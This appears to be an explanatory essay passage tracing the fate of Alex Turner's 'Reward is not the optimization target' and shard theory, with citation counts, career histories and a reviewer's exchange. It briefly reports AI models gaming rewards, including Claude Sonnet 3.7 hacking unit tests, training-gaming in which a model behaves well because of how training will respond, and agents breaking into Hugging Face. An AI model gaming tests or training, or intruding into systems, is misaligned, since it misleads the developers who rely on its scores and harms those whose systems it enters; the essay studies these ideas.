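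In October 2024 Turner gave a similar account and added two reasons. AI was moving quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect, and Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had persuaded him that arguing on the internet achieves little. As Turner remembered it, Critch advised him to do something other people don't know how to do, then wait for them to ask how he did it. He could then credit shard theory.

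Both accounts are recollections from more than a year later, by someone with a grievance against some of his readers. But they agree with each other and fit the dates. The complaint that the ideas were old can't be the main explanation, because the essay met the same complaint and people kept citing it. The lack of experimental evidence also explains less than it seems to, because Turner thought the maze study of March 2023 supplied the evidence he had lacked, yet he did not return to the theory.

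Critch's advice only partly worked. Steering vectors attracted attention, and Turner wrote in 2023 that he would not have tried the maze project or its interventions without shard theory, though he added that he had not yet carefully worked out how much credit the theory deserved. But anyone can subtract one set of activations from another without knowing what a shard is, so researchers who adopted the technique had little reason to ask about the theory behind it.

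Shard theory's two founders were tired, and outsiders could not continue the program that Udell had outlined in *Shard Theory* without a way to tell which values a network had learned, which nobody had. In October 2024 Turner still considered shard theory broadly correct, but he wished he had set out its claims as neat propositions, which are easier to criticize and correct.

The essay spread even though it left unclear what "reward" could refer to, so vagueness alone does not stop an idea from spreading. Some readers liked shard theory's informal guesses. One LessWrong commenter admired its supporters for saying how their intuitions about deep learning should affect people's views on particular questions, such as how likely an AI is to scheme against its developers. Loose ideas can guide opinions this way, but designing the next experiment from them is much harder. The missing definition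 is therefore a good explanation of why nobody took over from Pope and Turner, even if it is not why they stopped.

The rise of language models gave people another reason not to resume the work. In his retrospective on the essay, Turner said he was less committed to predicting which shards would form, because he no longer expected trained networks to be agents in themselves. He thought the most influential AIs would be language models connected to tools and other software, with the model serving as a tool. This can't fully explain why he stopped, since he already expected advanced AI to come from language modelling when he wrote the diamond plan.

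Later events have also counted against the expectation. By 2026 AI companies were using reinforcement learning to train language models that carry out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. If trained models act as agents, it matters what motives their rewards have produced, and Turner's reason for setting the question aside is now weaker.

He gave a more lasting reason in October 2024. He still found shard theory productive for thinking about language models, but their shards were less obvious to him. He could reason more easily about the shards of a person or of the maze-solving network than about those of Gemini Pro, a Google chatbot. The maze network was rewarded for reaching one object and tended to go to a few places. A chatbot learns from an enormous range of text before its first reward, so its shards can't be guessed from a short list of past rewards.

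Turner's departure from LessWrong came too late to have started the slowdown, since links to the shard theory post had already become rare by then. Around October 2024 he opened his own website, copied his 120 LessWrong posts to it and wrote that he no longer wanted to be on LessWrong. He said that the site, and parts of the community around it, did not meet his standards for discourse, truth-seeking or charity. The move may have made later work on shard theory less visible, because he did not plan to allow comments on the new site and posts there create no pingbacks. He did not leave LessWrong completely, and posted his reply about reward hacking there in December 2025.

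### What Turner and Pope did next

Pope turned to broader arguments about AI risk. In March 2023 he published a long reply to an interview in which Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would kill everyone. The reply, which cites the 2022 essay, reached 367 points on LessWrong, about 100 more than the main shard theory post. Three months later AXRP introduced Pope, still a doctoral student, as one of the leading researchers behind shard theory.

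By November 2023, Turner had joined Google DeepMind and was working on alignment methods for more capable systems. He and a colleague tried to use steering to raise Gemini's benchmark scores, but it didn't work. In 2025 he worked on consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore irrelevant cues. For example, a user might ask what 2 + 2 is and mention that a maths expert usually answers 5. The model learns to give the same answer it gave when asked without the cue. This method changes how a model behaves without requiring a theory of what it values.

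Turner kept the name "Team Shard" for the group he mentored. He and Alex Cloud, who run it together, list its main results as steering vectors, a way to control where a network learns things, a way to make unlearning harder to reverse, and a study of how training on a model's outputs can obscure its written reasoning. None of their titles mentions shards. Former members joined Anthropic and Redwood Research, and one became a research lead at MIRI, Nate Soares's institute. Cloud began as one of Turner's mentees and later joined Anthropic.

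The second of those results, gradient routing, is the most closely related to the old questions. It lets trainers choose which of a network's parameters each piece of training data can change. One application confined different behaviours of a reinforcement learner to different parts of its network. Trainers can therefore create some separation themselves, whether or not reward alone would produce separate shards.

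MATS's *Team Shard* page for winter 2027 applicants still offers formalizing shard theory as a project. It describes the time as "ripe" for putting the theory on a firmer mathematical footing and directs applicants to a forum comment for initial thoughts. Turner said in October 2024 that he hoped to supervise such work. The page gives more space to new training and steering methods, and the group is open to any empirical machine learning research that has a conceptual motivation and helps make AI safer. The program has therefore not formally ended, but its name now mostly refers to a group that works on other topics.

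Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026. According to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), Google had signed a contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose, without restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Turner had tried and failed to get safeguards added. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he explains that his campaign began when he objected to Google selling cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security, after the department's officers killed at least two people in January. He has since worked independently on ways to train a model so that certain properties of its behaviour stay fixed.

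In October 2026 Turner told a summit in New Delhi that the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years was one in three. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in Three* (2026) reports that he also urged companies to slow their largest training runs. His essay argued against one route to disaster, in which an AI takes control of its reward. Someone can accept that argument and still expect a disaster by another route, as Turner does, so his phrase is not a general reassurance about AI.

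### Why people kept using the phrase

The essay's main point does not depend on shard theory, so readers could accept it without accepting the theory. In his retrospective, Turner called the essay his most important post of 2022 and said it could inform thinking about everything from supervised fine-tuning to models that exploit flaws in their rewards, but in the same text he backed away from predicting shards.

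The phrase is also easy to apply. A reader can check whether any argument about a trained system assumes that the system wants what its training rewarded. If it does, the reader knows which step needs support. To apply shard theory to the same system, the reader would have to know what the system was rewarded for, in which situations, and what it was representing at the time.

The title may also have lasted because it is short and denies something. Other posts by Turner and Pope provide a rough test of this, because they belong to the same sequence and appeared within a few months of each other.

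| Post | Alignment Forum score | Comments | Rank in the 2022 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reward is not the optimization target" | 94 | 88 | 5 |
| "The shard theory of human values" | 74 | 33 | 49 |
| "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment" | 59 | 42 | 44 |
| "Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome" | 42 | 38 | 146 |

The post in the last row also makes a negative claim in its title, and voters ranked it far below the others. Turner's "Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems" came 13th, although its title is hard to repeat from memory. "Models Don't 'Get Reward'", a December 2022 post that cites the essay, has a shorter title than any of them and came 39th. A short negative title probably makes an idea easier to quote, but it is not enough to make people value the idea. The essay's subject probably mattered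 more, because anyone who discusses the risks of reinforcement learning needs some view about how reward shapes a system's goals.

Disagreement also kept the phrase in use. The essay received 88 comments on the Alignment Forum, compared with 33 for the shard theory post. Four later LessWrong posts rework its title: a flat contradiction, a joke about AI capabilities researchers, the October 2024 question about when reward is ever the target, and Turner's own reply about reward hacking. Critics who quote the phrase to reject it still remind people of it. Shard theory had plenty of critics too, but many of them complained that its claims were unclear, and that complaint is hard to turn into a memorable counter-slogan.

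People also found the essay useful for teaching. The posts that cite it include an introductory text on badly specified rewards, slides on the field of AI safety, and a request for the least misleading way to learn reinforcement learning. One commenter wrote that the essay had led them to reconsider several related beliefs about AI. But in October 2024 Turner thought that readers still had not fully understood it, and the popularity of its title is poor evidence that they had.

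Reward hacking then gave people a new reason to discuss the phrase. None of the 73 posts that cited the essay before 2025 has "reward hacking", "reward hacker" or "reward-seeking" in its title, but six of the 26 since then do. Two more have titles about training-gaming, in which a model behaves well because of how training will respond. Interest in reward hacking only partly explains why the essay lasted, though, because people were already linking to it steadily. Without those six posts, it would still have had 12 links in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 8 in the first eight months of 2026.

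### A review withdrawn and restored

Olli Järviniemi's review of the essay shows how the phrase can both help and mislead the same reader. He understood the difference between a training objective and a trained system's goal only after reading Turner. He placed the essay among the best posts of 2022 and said he referred to few posts as often. He also valued its argument against the belief that reinforcement learning agents seek reward by definition, and its advice to think about how each update changes a network.

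Even then, he thought the essay went somewhat too far and that there were reasonable arguments for taking reward maximization seriously. He considered it a good rule of thumb that trained models get high reward. He was also unsure what maximizing reward would mean, because several different things could count as the reward.

Järviniemi called the title a "sazen", a LessWrong term for a phrase that sums up an idea well for people who already understand it but doesn't convey it to people who don't. He preferred to describe reward as a "cognition-modifier, not terminal-goal". This is closer to the essay's argument because it describes what reward does as well as what it is not. But it is full of jargon, and people repeat the original title instead.

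He later retracted the review. When Turner asked why, he said he had felt insecure about not knowing the details of the algorithms in use and had been conforming to people who disagreed with Turner on related subjects. He now considered the retraction an overreaction and reinstated the review. He wrote that it was still true that agents do not optimize reward as a matter of definition.

Järviniemi did regret that a casual reader of the original could have concluded that models are unlikely to behave as though they optimize for reward, or that he thought so. He considered various forms of such behaviour very likely, and gave Claude Sonnet 3.7's hacking of unit tests as a real example. He was uncertain how strategic the behaviour would become.

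His example shows how much disagreement the phrase can hide. Turner and Järviniemi both endorse the essay and agree that reward is not a trained system's goal by definition. But Turner classes the hacking of tests as specification gaming, which he says the essay was never about, while Järviniemi classes it as reward-seeking, which he says the essay allows. They could agree on every fact about how Sonnet 3.7 behaves. Yet two readers could expect quite different behaviour from trained systems if one learned the phrase from Turner and the other from Järviniemi.

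The phrase is easiest to defend in Järviniemi's narrow sense, as a denial that agents seek reward by definition. People who read the title as a prediction that trained agents won't seek reward need separate evidence.

### Did karma spread the idea or follow it?

LessWrong shows popular posts to more people, so early votes can bring a post more readers, links and votes. Turner was well known on the site, and some people may have voted for the essay because he wrote it. But his reputation can't explain the differences between his own posts. Scores in the shard theory sequence, most of which he wrote or co-wrote, range from 23 to 94.

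Of the essay's 99 links, 61 existed by the end of 2023, before the review's final vote, so the review did not cause its early success. That success may instead have influenced the vote. LessWrong's tally of the most-cited posts came out on 16 December 2023, six days before the review phase was announced, so voters could see which posts other people had found useful.

Prominence alone does not seem to keep an idea in use. After the vote, LessWrong gave the top 50 posts special treatment and collected them on a new page with the winners of earlier years. The shard theory post only just qualified, in 49th place, and links to it still fell to four in 2024 and two in 2025. "Reward is not the optimization target" may have gained more from finishing 5th, so the comparison does not rule out that the vote somewhat increased its use.

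Voters might also have favoured the essay's side of the argument. "Reward IS the Optimization Target" has a score of −2, which could mean that voters punished disagreement or that they thought the post was weak. They did not reject criticism in general, since Lawrence Chan's appraisal of shard theory has 151 points and Geoffrey Miller's critique has 89. Social pressure can also work against an idea. Järviniemi withdrew his endorsement partly because people around him disagreed with Turner, and restored it without having changed his mind about the basic point.

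These records cover one community and miss most of the ways an idea can matter. Pingbacks don't record when an engineer designs a grader differently after reading the essay, or when a researcher uses steering vectors because of work that shard theory inspired. The yearly counts also depend on how many posts people publish on LessWrong each year, though this affects the decline in each idea's count more than the comparison between the two. Someone could measure influence more directly by reading all the citing posts, recording whether each one relies on the claim, disputes it or mentions it in passing, and checking whether its conclusions would change if the claim were false.
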